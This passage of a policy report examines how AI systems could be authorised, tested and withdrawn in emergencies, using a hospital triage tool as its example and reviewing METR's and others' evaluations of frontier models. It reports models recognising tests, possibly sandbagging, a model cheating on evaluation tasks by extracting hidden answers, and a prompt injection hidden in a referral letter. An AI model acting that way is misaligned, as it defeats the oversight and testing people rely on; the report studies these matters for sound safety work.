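American law does let the government skip checks on AI, but only for its own systems. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in April 2025, requires agencies to take precautions with "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The precautions include testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and human oversight.

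An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these rules for a particular system. The officer must determine in writing that following the rule would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary, and the officer can revoke it at any time.

The written reasons and the public summary are real safeguards, and neither Article 46 nor the framework for frontier models requires any disclosure to the public. But the officer who waives the rules is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency. The NHS app's Approve It team had a similar conflict of interest. The memorandum also does not cover national security systems. A separate presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directs the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to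 their staff.

### Powers to stop

An emergency can also require an AI system to be withdrawn quickly. In the EU, market surveillance authorities will be able to order a dangerous high-risk system off the market, and the Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict or recall it. In the United States, no statute gives any official a general power of this kind over AI models, so the Commerce Department had to use export controls.

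Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, sponsored a bipartisan bill in July that would fill the gap. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the homeland security department could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. The Center for American Progress also wants the president to have clear power to restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn the decision.

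Officials with the power to stop an AI system may be too cautious, as critics say the FDA is, and keep a temporary ban longer than the evidence justifies. Like a power to release a system, this power needs an expiry date so that someone has to look at the evidence again.

### Bills in Congress and a law in California

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

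Three later proposals would leave stronger state laws in place: the SAFE AI Act from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy published an outline of their act on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), and a discussion draft followed around the start of December. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would go furthest by requiring approval before any advanced model is released, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

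None of the three is law. All would apply to advanced models at any time, so they resemble ordinary drug approval more than an EUA. They would still be useful in an emergency, because a Commerce regulator that had spent several years evaluating models would know, as the FDA did in 2020, which parts of its usual evaluation it was skipping when a government asked for a decision in a week. If Congress required approval before release, it would also need to provide an emergency exception. American law does not need one while companies can release models freely.

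California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in September 2025, relies on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The attorney general can seek fines from companies that break these rules. The Act does not require an outside body to certify models or let the emergency office order one off the market. So the office may receive an early warning about a dangerous system, but it would have to rely on other laws or on the developer to act on that warning.

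### Comparison with the EUA

The table compares the routes already in force with the EUA on five points.

| Route | Trigger | Standard | Publication | Expiry | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUA | Health secretary's declaration | May be effective; benefits outweigh risks; no adequate alternative | Authorisations and reasons public, refusals mostly not | When the declaration ends | By the FDA, if the conditions no longer hold or safety requires it |
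| Article 46 | Exceptional reasons, judged case by case | Compliance with all high-risk requirements | Notice to the Commission and member states | Limited period, no maximum | By the national authority, if the Commission finds it unjustified |
| US voluntary framework | Model crosses a classified cyber threshold | Unpublished | None | Review lasts up to 30 days | No approval to revoke |
| OMB waiver | A rule would increase risk or obstruct critical operations | Written risk assessment | Public summary | No fixed date | By the agency's chief AI officer, at any time |

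Of these, only the EUA divides the decision between two authorities, the health secretary and the FDA. The division let the public tell which official was responsible for what, though it did not keep politics out of the FDA's decisions on hydroxychloroquine or plasma. Under Article 46, one national authority decides both whether the situation is exceptional and whether the system complies. A government that wanted a particular system would need to persuade only that authority, at least until another country objected.

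Article 46 has a better expiry rule than the EUA. An EU authorisation lasts only while someone is completing the missing assessment, whereas an EUA can continue until a politician chooses to end the declaration behind it. The EU rule would still be weak if notified bodies were as overloaded as they were when the EU tightened its medical device law, because the authority could extend the authorisation for as long as the queue lasted. A fixed expiry date would make the authority explain any extension.

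The emergency routes for AI are weakest on publication. When the FDA revoked the EUA for hydroxychloroquine in June 2020, it published its reasons, so doctors abroad could act on them. If an EU authority withdrew an AI system it had authorised in an emergency, Article 46 would not oblige it to tell hospitals in other countries that were using the same system.

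## What can testing show about an AI system in days or weeks?

An official using any of these legal routes would still need evidence about the AI system, and might have only days or weeks to collect it. Testers could run the system thousands of times in that period and find nothing wrong. The strength of that evidence would depend on the number of tests and how closely they resembled conditions in the emergency.

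### What a clean run of tests proves

Some surgeons were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that complications could still happen, and gave a rule for how high the risk might be. If n patients have had no complications, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence.

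The rule comes from simple probability. If a system fails in a share p of cases, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes all of n tests, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. This approximation works well when n is above 30. So 300 tests without a failure show a failure rate below about 1 per cent, and 3,000 show one below about 0.1 per cent. A single failure in 3,000 tests raises the limit to about 0.16 per cent.

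These limits can allow many failures when many people depend on a system. Suppose the triage tool from the earlier example ranks 50,000 patients a week across all hospitals, and a failure means sending someone in danger to the back of the queue. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the tool could still do this to 50 patients a week. To be confident of fewer than one a week, testers would need 150,000 tests without a failure.

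The tests must also be independent, which software tests often are not. A thousand successful tests of Japan's tracing app on iPhones would not have revealed the fault on Android phones. The same problem arises if errors cluster in particular hospitals because of how each records data. Suppose testers take 30 cases from each of ten hospitals, and the correlation between cases from the same hospital is 0.1. By a standard adjustment, the 300 cases are then equivalent to only about 77 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent.

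Running more tests cannot make up for testing on the wrong patients. The 3/n rule assumes that the tests contain the same kinds of case the system will be used on, in roughly the same proportions. Early in an epidemic nobody knows what mix of cases to expect, because doctors are still learning who falls ill and with what symptoms, and staff work differently when the wards are full.

Suppose the tool fails on one ordinary patient in 10,000, but on one in ten with the new disease. If testers use 3,000 records from before the epidemic, they will probably see no failures and report a rate below 0.1 per cent. If a fifth of the patients arriving at hospital then have the new disease, the tool will fail on about 2 per cent of all patients, 20 times the reported limit. That limit may also not hold for a small group of patients. If only 60 of the 3,000 records are of pregnant women, finding no failures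 among them shows only that their failure rate is below about 5 per cent.

For a system that defends a power grid, "representative" has even less meaning, because attackers look for the inputs on which it fails.

### Five quick methods and a triage tool

Testers can reduce this problem by using cases closer to the emergency, but this usually takes longer. The table lists five methods from weakest to strongest. The times are rough estimates for the triage tool, and assume that hospitals have already agreed to take part and can connect the tool to their records.

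| Method | Time | Patients with the new disease | Staff's reaction | Effect on deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on past cases | 2–3 days | Only if some hospitals already have records | Not tested | Not tested |
| Adversarial testing by outsiders | 1 week | Invented cases | Not tested | Not tested |
| Unseen running beside human decisions | 2 weeks | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Staged release to a few sites | 2 weeks | Yes | Tested | Only severe harm |
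| Randomised staggered rollout | 4 weeks or more | Yes | Tested | Measured |

In a replay, the tool ranks patients from old records and testers compare its rankings with what happened to the patients. A computer can process 100,000 records overnight, so testers spend most of their time checking the results by age, ethnicity and hospital. If they use the exact settings hospitals will use, they should catch faults such as a wrong threshold. But the developer may have trained the tool on the same records, as happened with some Covid-19 models in 2020. The records also reflect earlier decisions. If nurses saw a patient at once and saved her life, her record may look like that of someone who was never in danger, and a tool that correctly ranked her as urgent will seem to have raised a false alarm.

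Adversarial testing finds problems that old records do not contain. Outsiders spend a week trying to make the tool fail. They might leave out a blood pressure reading, describe chest pain in another language or, if the tool uses a language model, hide an instruction in a referral letter telling it to rank the patient first. One serious failure may be enough to delay release. If the testers find none, the failure rate is still unknown, because they chose the cases and another team with more time might have found a failure. In June 2025 METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reported spending about one workday on each of several Chinese models, trying to bring out their full abilities. It acknowledged that better supporting software might have revealed much more.

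With unseen running, the tool ranks real patients as they arrive, while staff, who cannot see its rankings, decide as usual. Suppose a tenth of hospitals do this for one week, then wait another week to see patients' outcomes. If the trial covers 5,000 patients and 2 per cent die within a week of arriving, there will be 100 deaths. If the tool ranked 90 of those 100 patients as urgent, the true share it would catch is probably between 82 and 95 per cent. Doctors can also review the cases where the tool and the nurse disagreed, without knowing which ranking came from the tool. If there are 500 such cases and each takes five minutes, three doctors can finish in two days. Unseen running mostly avoids the problem of unrepresentative cases, but it cannot show whether staff would follow the tool's advice or whether patients would do better if they did.

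In a staged release, a few hospitals use the tool for real, which tests how staff react. This is a good way to find disastrous faults but a poor way to measure benefits. In a tenth of hospitals, about 100 patients would normally die each week. A working tool would reduce this to 90 and a failing one would raise it to 104, but chance alone often changes the number of deaths by ten in either direction. The hidden fault in the earlier example would kill about 500 people in these hospitals in its first week, and staff would notice within days.

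To measure the effect on deaths, the authority can introduce the tool at different hospitals in random order. Canada staggered its start across provinces, but not randomly. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial if all the hospitals eventually get the tool. Suppose half the hospitals start immediately while the other half wait, and the authority counts deaths among patients who arrive in the first three weeks, allowing a fourth week for follow-up. In each half, about 1,500 patients would die without the tool. With it, about 1,350 would die if the tool works and 1,560 if it fails.

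The earlier calculations assumed that a four-week trial always gives the right answer. Here, if differences between hospitals double the statistical variance, an authority that picked whichever explanation fitted the result better would be wrong about 9 per cent of the time. If the trial covered a single region with a tenth of the patients, the authority would be wrong about a third of the time. A small country would therefore learn more by joining a trial with its neighbours than by running its own.

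Testers can carry out the first two methods while hospitals run the tool unseen, but if the tool works, releasing it later means fewer lives saved. In the earlier example, where the tool had a 40 per cent chance of working, releasing it at once with a trial alongside saved 704 lives on average. If hospitals ran it unseen for two weeks first, and this caught half of the failing tools, the average would be 672. The delay is worthwhile if unseen running would reveal the hidden fault and the chance of that fault is above about 0.6 per cent.

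### Models that can recognise a test

Epic's scores turn a patient's measurements into a number. A triage tool could instead use a large language model, which can read doctors' notes but is harder to test because it may be able to distinguish a test from real use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. Each model received records of 413 tests and 333 real uses, and answered up to five questions about where each record came from. On AUROC, the measure used for Epic's software, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six models and found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the models' internal activity.

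Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. It might behave better because it is being tested, or worse because it treats a simulation as harmless. It might also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities. Li and colleagues measured whether models could recognise a test when asked, which does not show whether they do so unprompted or behave differently as a result.

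The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its internal activity, they could make it behave during a test as it did with real users. But the same paper cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' statements that they are being tested have little effect on their behaviour. Both findings can be true, because a model can be capable of behaving differently in tests without usually doing so.

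In early 2026 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, declined to issue a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because the model appeared to recognise the tests. Apollo would have needed further experiments to tell whether the model was behaving well only because it was being tested, and Anthropic was about to release it.

A triage tool is probably less likely than a general-purpose assistant to behave differently when tested, because ranking patients gives it fewer reasons to do so. Invented patients would still be a poor choice for the main test, since their records may be tidier than real ones. Unseen running uses real patients in their normal order, so the model has few signs that it is being tested.

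### Retraining and updates

Testers who find a fault will want the developer to fix it quickly, but a fix can raise the test score without improving behaviour elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues describe experiments on older Claude models at Anthropic. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas carried over better, and the model almost stopped misbehaving in a test where it faced fictional dilemmas itself.

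Suppose outsiders find 50 cases in which the triage tool misses signs of sepsis, and the developer trains it on those cases. The tool may then pass all 50 and still miss sepsis in patients whose notes use different words. To check for this, the testers would need to hold back other sepsis cases that the developer has never seen, and use a new set for each test.

An update causes a similar problem even when nobody is trying to fix a test result, because a clean run of 3,000 tests applies only to the version that passed them. Testers can repeat a replay overnight after each update, but not a four-week rollout. The NHS app's developers released a new version every week, and at that rate the triage tool would go through four versions during the trial. The authority could freeze the tool until the trial ends, but hospitals would then have to keep using it with any faults found in the meantime.

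Testers can sometimes save time by arguing that an earlier model's results still hold for a new one. In November 2025 METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, partly by extending its earlier findings about GPT-5. It judged that the changes in architecture, training incentives and what the model could do in the world were not critical to the risks it was assessing. This approach is reasonable for a small update, but outsiders can rarely see all the changes, so the argument is only as reliable as the developer's account of them.

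Testing may start before the final version of an AI system exists. METR published its summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, but its observations dated from 23 September and concerned a snapshot that METR later labelled "Model 3 Early".

### What evaluators could not conclude

METR's reports best show what outside experts can learn, in a short period before release, about a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. In them, METR mostly assesses whether a model could automate AI research, which might speed up AI development beyond what people could manage. This is harder to judge than whether a triage tool ranks patients well, because nobody has a set of correct answers to compare with the model's.

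In June 2026 METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly establish the limit of the model's abilities. The tasks were not hard enough to show that limit. METR thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

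Later that month METR had a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated on its tests, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that it completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 if it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400.

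METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded, from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model would not fully automate AI research. The reasoning is plausible, but most of METR's confidence came from evidence outside the test. METR also said that it could not check whether future models were hiding misbehaviour from the developer's monitoring in an ordinary evaluation before release, because that requires deep access to internal systems.

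Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR had ten business days (two weeks) of access, about half of the 30 days that the American order allows for government review. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and supplemented this with its own tests.

METR had ten business days again for Claude Opus 5.5, and ran five tasks. It said the work was not meant to verify whether the model stayed within the thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy, and that it had not assessed particular alignment properties, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model, found that its AI research abilities were still far from sufficient to replace the company's own researchers. According to the executive summary,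 external testing had "produced findings consistent with this determination". That may be accurate, but METR's caveats appear later in the document, so an official who read only the summary could mistake two weeks of limited testing for outside confirmation.

More access allowed METR to go further. In early 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's argument for a very low risk was not adequately supported, even with some non-public material. Later that year, METR saw much more of the company's internal data. Its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider testing only the public model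 would have had little chance of reaching either judgement.

This deeper work took far longer than ten business days. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two such assessments, one from February to March 2026 and the other from August to October 2026. The public also saw less of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the important redactions.

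METR's researchers reported in November that models' abilities in AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In an emergency, testers would have no time to design new tasks that a stronger model could not easily complete.

Evaluators could do some of the slow work before an emergency. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's, so that outsiders could understand the company's systems nearly as well as the company does. If a government wanted to use one of those models in an emergency, such a team could start testing the proposed use on the first day, because it would already know how the model had changed since its last assessment and which internal records to ask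 for.

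## How should a provisional certificate be granted, published and withdrawn?

METR staff who already know a company's systems could start testing on the first day of an emergency, but somebody would still have to decide what hospitals may do with the results. A provisional certificate can record that decision. It covers one named use, is issued on incomplete evidence, and carries conditions and an expiry date.

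### Three proposals

In *Artificial intelligence in a crisis needs ethics with urgency* (2020), Tzachor, Whittlestone and colleagues at Cambridge argued for doing AI ethics faster in an emergency instead of leaving it out. They accepted that AI could save lives in a pandemic, but thought that rapid release raised ethical problems that existing methods could not handle. According to a summary from the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *AI in a crisis needs ethics with urgency* (CSER, 2020), they proposed at minimum a rapid attempt to foresee risks, a process to ensure that the system behaves as intended, and continuing independent oversight. Whittlestone also wanted more technical expertise at every level of a system's development and use, according to Heaven (2020), in *If AI is going to help us in a crisis*.

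The Cambridge researchers expected these checks to speed up the use of AI by strengthening public trust. Experience with the tracing apps only partly supports this. NHS app users who felt they lacked clear evidence that it worked were more likely to stop using it, so evidence probably helps. But support for the app still halved in little more than a year, even though it had an ethics board, published code and a design that protected privacy.

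CDEI studied certification in fields such as aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity. The last part of its *Six lessons* series reports that effective schemes are transparent, adaptable and interoperable (other countries can accept their certificates). Transparent schemes explained their goals, methods and results in a form that people could use, but did not publish everything. CDEI also found that some sustainability labels had little impact because consumers did not recognise them, and that a more detailed certificate may need to expire sooner if the product keeps changing.

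*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) draws on discussions among former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists, convened by the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation. Its main lesson is that a regulator has much more power before a product goes on sale than afterwards, because the company needs its approval. It also concludes that regulators should judge safety and benefit together, and that FDA methods suit a particular application much better than a general-purpose model, whose uses nobody can list in advance. It takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency.

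The proposals differ on what to check. Checking that a system behaves as intended would have caught the fault in Japan's tracing app, but it would not have shown whether a working app reduced infections. The AI Now Institute would also require evidence of benefit. The proposals also differ on when to check. CDEI and the Cambridge researchers rely heavily on oversight after release, which is when the AI Now Institute thinks regulators are weakest. The FDA's record on antibody tests supports the institute's view, since one test stayed on the agency's list for 359 days before being refused authorisation. But Norway's regulator stopped a tracing app two months after its launch. A certifier can combine the two approaches by making the later checks a condition of the permission, so that the permission ends if nobody carries them out.

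A procedure based on these proposals and on the pandemic cases would have eight steps:

1. Choose the requirements and the evaluators before an emergency.
2. Name one narrow use.
3. Announce the minimum evidence before any results exist.
4. Publish a list of what nobody has tested.
5. Make an evaluation plan a condition of release.
6. Set an expiry date.
7. Name the events that will end the permission early.
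8. Delete personal data at the end.

### Requirements and evaluators chosen in advance

The FDA had no framework for deciding which Covid-19 tests the country needed, so it accepted every application and fell behind. South Korea, by contrast, had made its arrangements with manufacturers before the pandemic.

Some preparation for AI has begun. UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a minister's written answer of 3 December, states that the government's AI Security Institute tests the most capable models before release and will soon publish details of new international technical standards. But standards for general models cannot establish whether a particular tool ranks patients well. A health service would have to write its own requirements for the few uses it is most likely to want in an emergency.

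The evaluators also need a right to test. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September the developer of one of the strongest models declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute. Developers can do this because the testing is voluntary. Before an emergency, a health service could sign contracts that require its suppliers to accept testing by a named evaluator within days. If several countries agreed on the same requirements, one evaluation could serve all of them, much as WHO's emergency listing helped 101 countries to admit vaccines.

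### A narrow use, and who declares the emergency

The certificate should cover a specific task rather than a model. An evaluator can test "ranking adults who arrive at an emergency department", whereas "supporting clinical decisions" could include sending patients home. The certificate should also name the exact version, settings and surrounding software. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argues that in AI agents, better supporting software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, so evaluators who test only the model may miss much of what matters (reported in EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

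Certifying a tool for limited uses does not prevent other uses. Doctors could prescribe hydroxychloroquine to patients whom its emergency authorisation did not cover. Software is easier to restrict when the developer runs it on its own servers, because the developer can refuse requests from hospitals not named in the certificate. It cannot do this with a model that it has published for anyone to download.

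Developers should have no say in whether there is an emergency, because they will claim one if it lets them sell on weaker evidence. A minister should declare the emergency and describe the need, for example that more patients are arriving than nurses can assess, and the certifier should consider only products that might meet that need. The American system, unlike Article 46 of the EU's AI Act, already divides the decision in this way, but politics still influenced the choice of hydroxychloroquine. A minister could still tailor a declaration to a favoured product, so the declaration should not name one, and the certifier should invite competing tools.

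### Minimum evidence announced before the results

The clearest success among the FDA's emergency decisions was announcing its requirements for vaccines before any results existed. A certifier could set requirements for the triage tool in the same way. It could require that, in a trial where nurses don't see the tool's rankings, the tool ranks as urgent at least 85 per cent of the patients who die within a week, and that the lower end of the confidence interval is above 75 per cent. A tool that flagged 85 of 100 such patients would pass, because the interval runs from about 76 to 91 per cent. A tool that flagged 17 of 20 would also score 85 per cent, but it would fail because its interval starts at 62 per cent.

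A tool could satisfy that rule by ranking every patient as urgent, which would catch every death but help nobody. CDEI warns about measurements that reward the wrong behaviour. The certifier should therefore also limit the share of patients the tool may rank as urgent, perhaps to a quarter. Both limits test only accuracy, so the trial after release should test whether patients do better.

Strict conditions can do harm by delaying help. In the earlier example, running the system unseen for two weeks was worthwhile only if the chance of a disastrous hidden fault was above about 0.6 per cent, but a chance that small is hard to rule out for new software.

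Filling in forms does not reveal faults in the tool. If the tool has a 40 per cent chance of working, a form that delays release by a week leads to 40 more deaths on average, so the certifier should require as little paperwork as possible before release and collect the rest while hospitals use the tool.

### A list of what nobody has tested

A certificate based on weak evidence may mislead people more than no certificate at all. In 2020 some sellers of unreviewed antibody tests falsely claimed FDA approval. Cotra (2026) raises a similar worry about frontier models in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" them, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply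 taught the models to do well on those tests.

Cotra's argument is strong when applied to a general claim that a frontier model is safe, and a certifier asked to make that claim in an emergency should refuse. It is weaker for the triage tool, because hospitals can count deaths. The AI Now Institute makes much the same distinction, but adds that developers must document the general model, including its training data, before anyone can evaluate an application built on it.

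Even a sound certificate can mislead if readers miss what it leaves untested, as they could easily have missed METR's caveats about Claude Opus 5.5. The certifier should list the untested matters on the first page, in the same type size as the results, and forbid the developer to advertise the certificate without that list. Some readers will still see only the word "certificate", and a label such as "provisional: effect on deaths unknown" would help them.

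### Evaluation as a condition of release

Recruiting for a trial is much harder once people can get the product without joining, as American researchers found with convalescent plasma. The certificate for the triage tool should therefore be valid only in hospitals that the authority randomly chooses to start early, with the hospitals that start later serving as the comparison. This also gives the certifier some of the power that the AI Now Institute says regulators lose after release, because the developer cannot supply the remaining hospitals until the trial has a result. The authority should keep the data, have an outside team analyse them, and publish the result whatever it is.

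A hospital in the comparison group could fairly object that its patients were missing out if the tool were known to work. But the tool has a 40 per cent chance of working, so the patients might equally be avoiding harm. The authority can promise them the tool as soon as the results justify it.

### Expiry dates and renewal

Temporary permissions tend to become permanent because officials gain little by ending them, and some of the FDA's emergency authorisations nearly have. With an expiry date, a permission ends unless someone renews it. For the triage tool, a six-week certificate would allow four weeks for a trial and two weeks to analyse it. Renewal should require new results, published with the decision. The certifier could allow one four-week extension if the trial was running properly but had too few patients. After that, the developer would have to apply for an ordinary certificate.

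A firm expiry date will sometimes remove a useful tool. If the certifier learned nothing from the trial and the chance that the tool works was still 40 per cent, withdrawing it would lead to 16 more deaths a week on average. The rule is still worth having because without it the developer and the hospitals would have little reason to finish the trial, and a finished trial is worth far more than 16 lives a week.

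Hospitals' dependence on a certified tool is a bigger practical obstacle to withdrawing it than the law. A hospital that has moved its triage nurses to other wards cannot easily give up the tool when the certificate expires, and its managers will lobby for an extension. The certificate should require each hospital to keep enough trained nurses on every shift to do triage by hand.

### Triggers for withdrawal

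A trigger is a number or event, fixed before release, that suspends a provisional certificate until the certifier has investigated. Officials in charge of Japan's tracing app had not written down beforehand what number would mean failure, and when warnings fell, they took it as a sign of success.

Suppose half of the hospitals use the triage tool, and about 500 patients would normally die each week in each half. The certifier could suspend the tool if deaths in the hospitals using it exceeded deaths in the others by more than 100 in any week. If differences between hospitals double the statistical variance, as in the earlier example, a tool with no effect would set off this trigger by chance about one week in 80. A hidden fault that killed thousands would set it off at once. A tool that added 20 deaths a week would set it off only about one week in 27, so the trial is still needed to detect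 failures of that size.

Waiting for deaths would also reveal some faults too late. Hospitals could feed a few invented emergencies into the tool every morning, using the same settings as for real patients, and suspend it if it ranked any of them low. This daily check would have revealed the Japanese fault on the day the faulty version came out, instead of four months later. A software change should also be a trigger, unless the evaluator has already tested the new version.

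An outside judge, rather than the developer, should decide whether a trigger has been met, because some triggers depend on judgement. METR, for example, thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Counting deaths takes less judgement, but the certifier should still decide before release which deaths to count.

### Deleting the data

A minister promised that Singapore's contact tracing data would be used only for contact tracing, but the police could still demand it because a general law overrode the promise. Deleting the data is a better safeguard, since nobody can hand over records that no longer exist. A provisional certificate should therefore set a date for deletion, and the law should bar other uses of the data until then.

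Deleting data early can also make evaluation harder. Several countries deleted their tracing data before anyone had examined the apps thoroughly. England and Wales sensibly deleted personal data but kept anonymous statistics. For the triage tool, the authority could keep weekly totals for each hospital, the software version and the test results, and delete patients' records six months after expiry, once a second team had repeated the analysis. Deleting those records does not remove what a tool retrained on them has learned, so the certificate should either forbid retraining or require the developer to delete the retrained version as well.

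### A certificate for the triage tool

The certificate might look like this, if the tool had caught 90 of 100 deaths in unseen running:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Ranking adults on arrival at emergency departments, as advice to a nurse who decides |
| Product | Version 1.0, with the listed settings and supporting software |
| Evidence | Ranked as urgent 90 of 100 patients who died within a week (range 82–95 per cent), in two weeks of unseen running |
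| Not tested | Effect on deaths; how staff respond to the advice; children; pregnant women |
| Condition | Only in hospitals drawn at random to start early; results published whatever they show |
| Expiry | Six weeks after issue, with one possible extension of four weeks |
| Suspension | More than 100 extra deaths in a week compared with the other hospitals; a missed daily test case; any untested change |
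| Data | Patients' records deleted six months after expiry; hospital totals kept |
| Evaluator | Name, source of funds, and anything the developer withheld or redacted |

The hospital is the tool's user, but the patients bear the consequences. The AI Now Institute stresses this difference because the buyers of AI systems often have much more power than the people they use them on. Patients would need a plain-language notice in the waiting room that a computer program is advising the nurse and that they can ask for an assessment without it.

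### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, says in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. Gyges considers this a form of payment, since access to models is what the companies sell. Evaluating a model without using it is hard, but a certifier could remove most of the objection by buying access itself.

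Gyges also criticises METR on grounds other than its free use of models. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it worked in a shared research centre that also hosted some of those employees. It had about 35 employees, while Anthropic had thousands. Gyges also traces ten million dollars of METR's funding, through the research organisation RAND, to a foundation whose main donors had invested in Anthropic. Gyges cannot prove that the foundation meant the money for METR, but thinks it probably did. These ties do not show that METR's findings are biased, and in November it published a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic, but similar ties would disqualify many accountants from auditing a company.

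METR at least has its own funding, and announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But charity may not be a stable basis for a public function, and few other evaluators could raise as much. The usual alternative is company fees, which the FDA has used since 1992. The AI Now Institute accepts that the fees pay for enough reviewers, but criticises the rule that makes the FDA submit its budgets to the companies that pay them. A levy on all large developers, set by law and paid to the certifier whatever it decides, would raise money from companies without giving them this influence. The certifier, not the developer, would then choose the evaluator.

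### Who may publish

Two developers let outside evaluators into their offices in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic gave six METR staff access in October, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study or test AI models. The table compares three of the arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
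|---|---|---|---|
| Team and period | Six staff | Six staff, four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, six weeks |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Limited to agreed questions | A handful of models and selected tests and records |
| Redaction | Anthropic decides what falls into agreed categories | OpenAI may request it, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it, and bars results on internal-only models |
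| May disclose the limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can ask for more access, which OpenAI may refuse, and will publish both its requests and the refusals. It states that its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman pledged in September. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's part resembles contract work, because OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings.

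The right to describe the limits of an evaluation matters most to a certifier. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can make the refusal public. A certifier could record such a refusal in the "not tested" entry.

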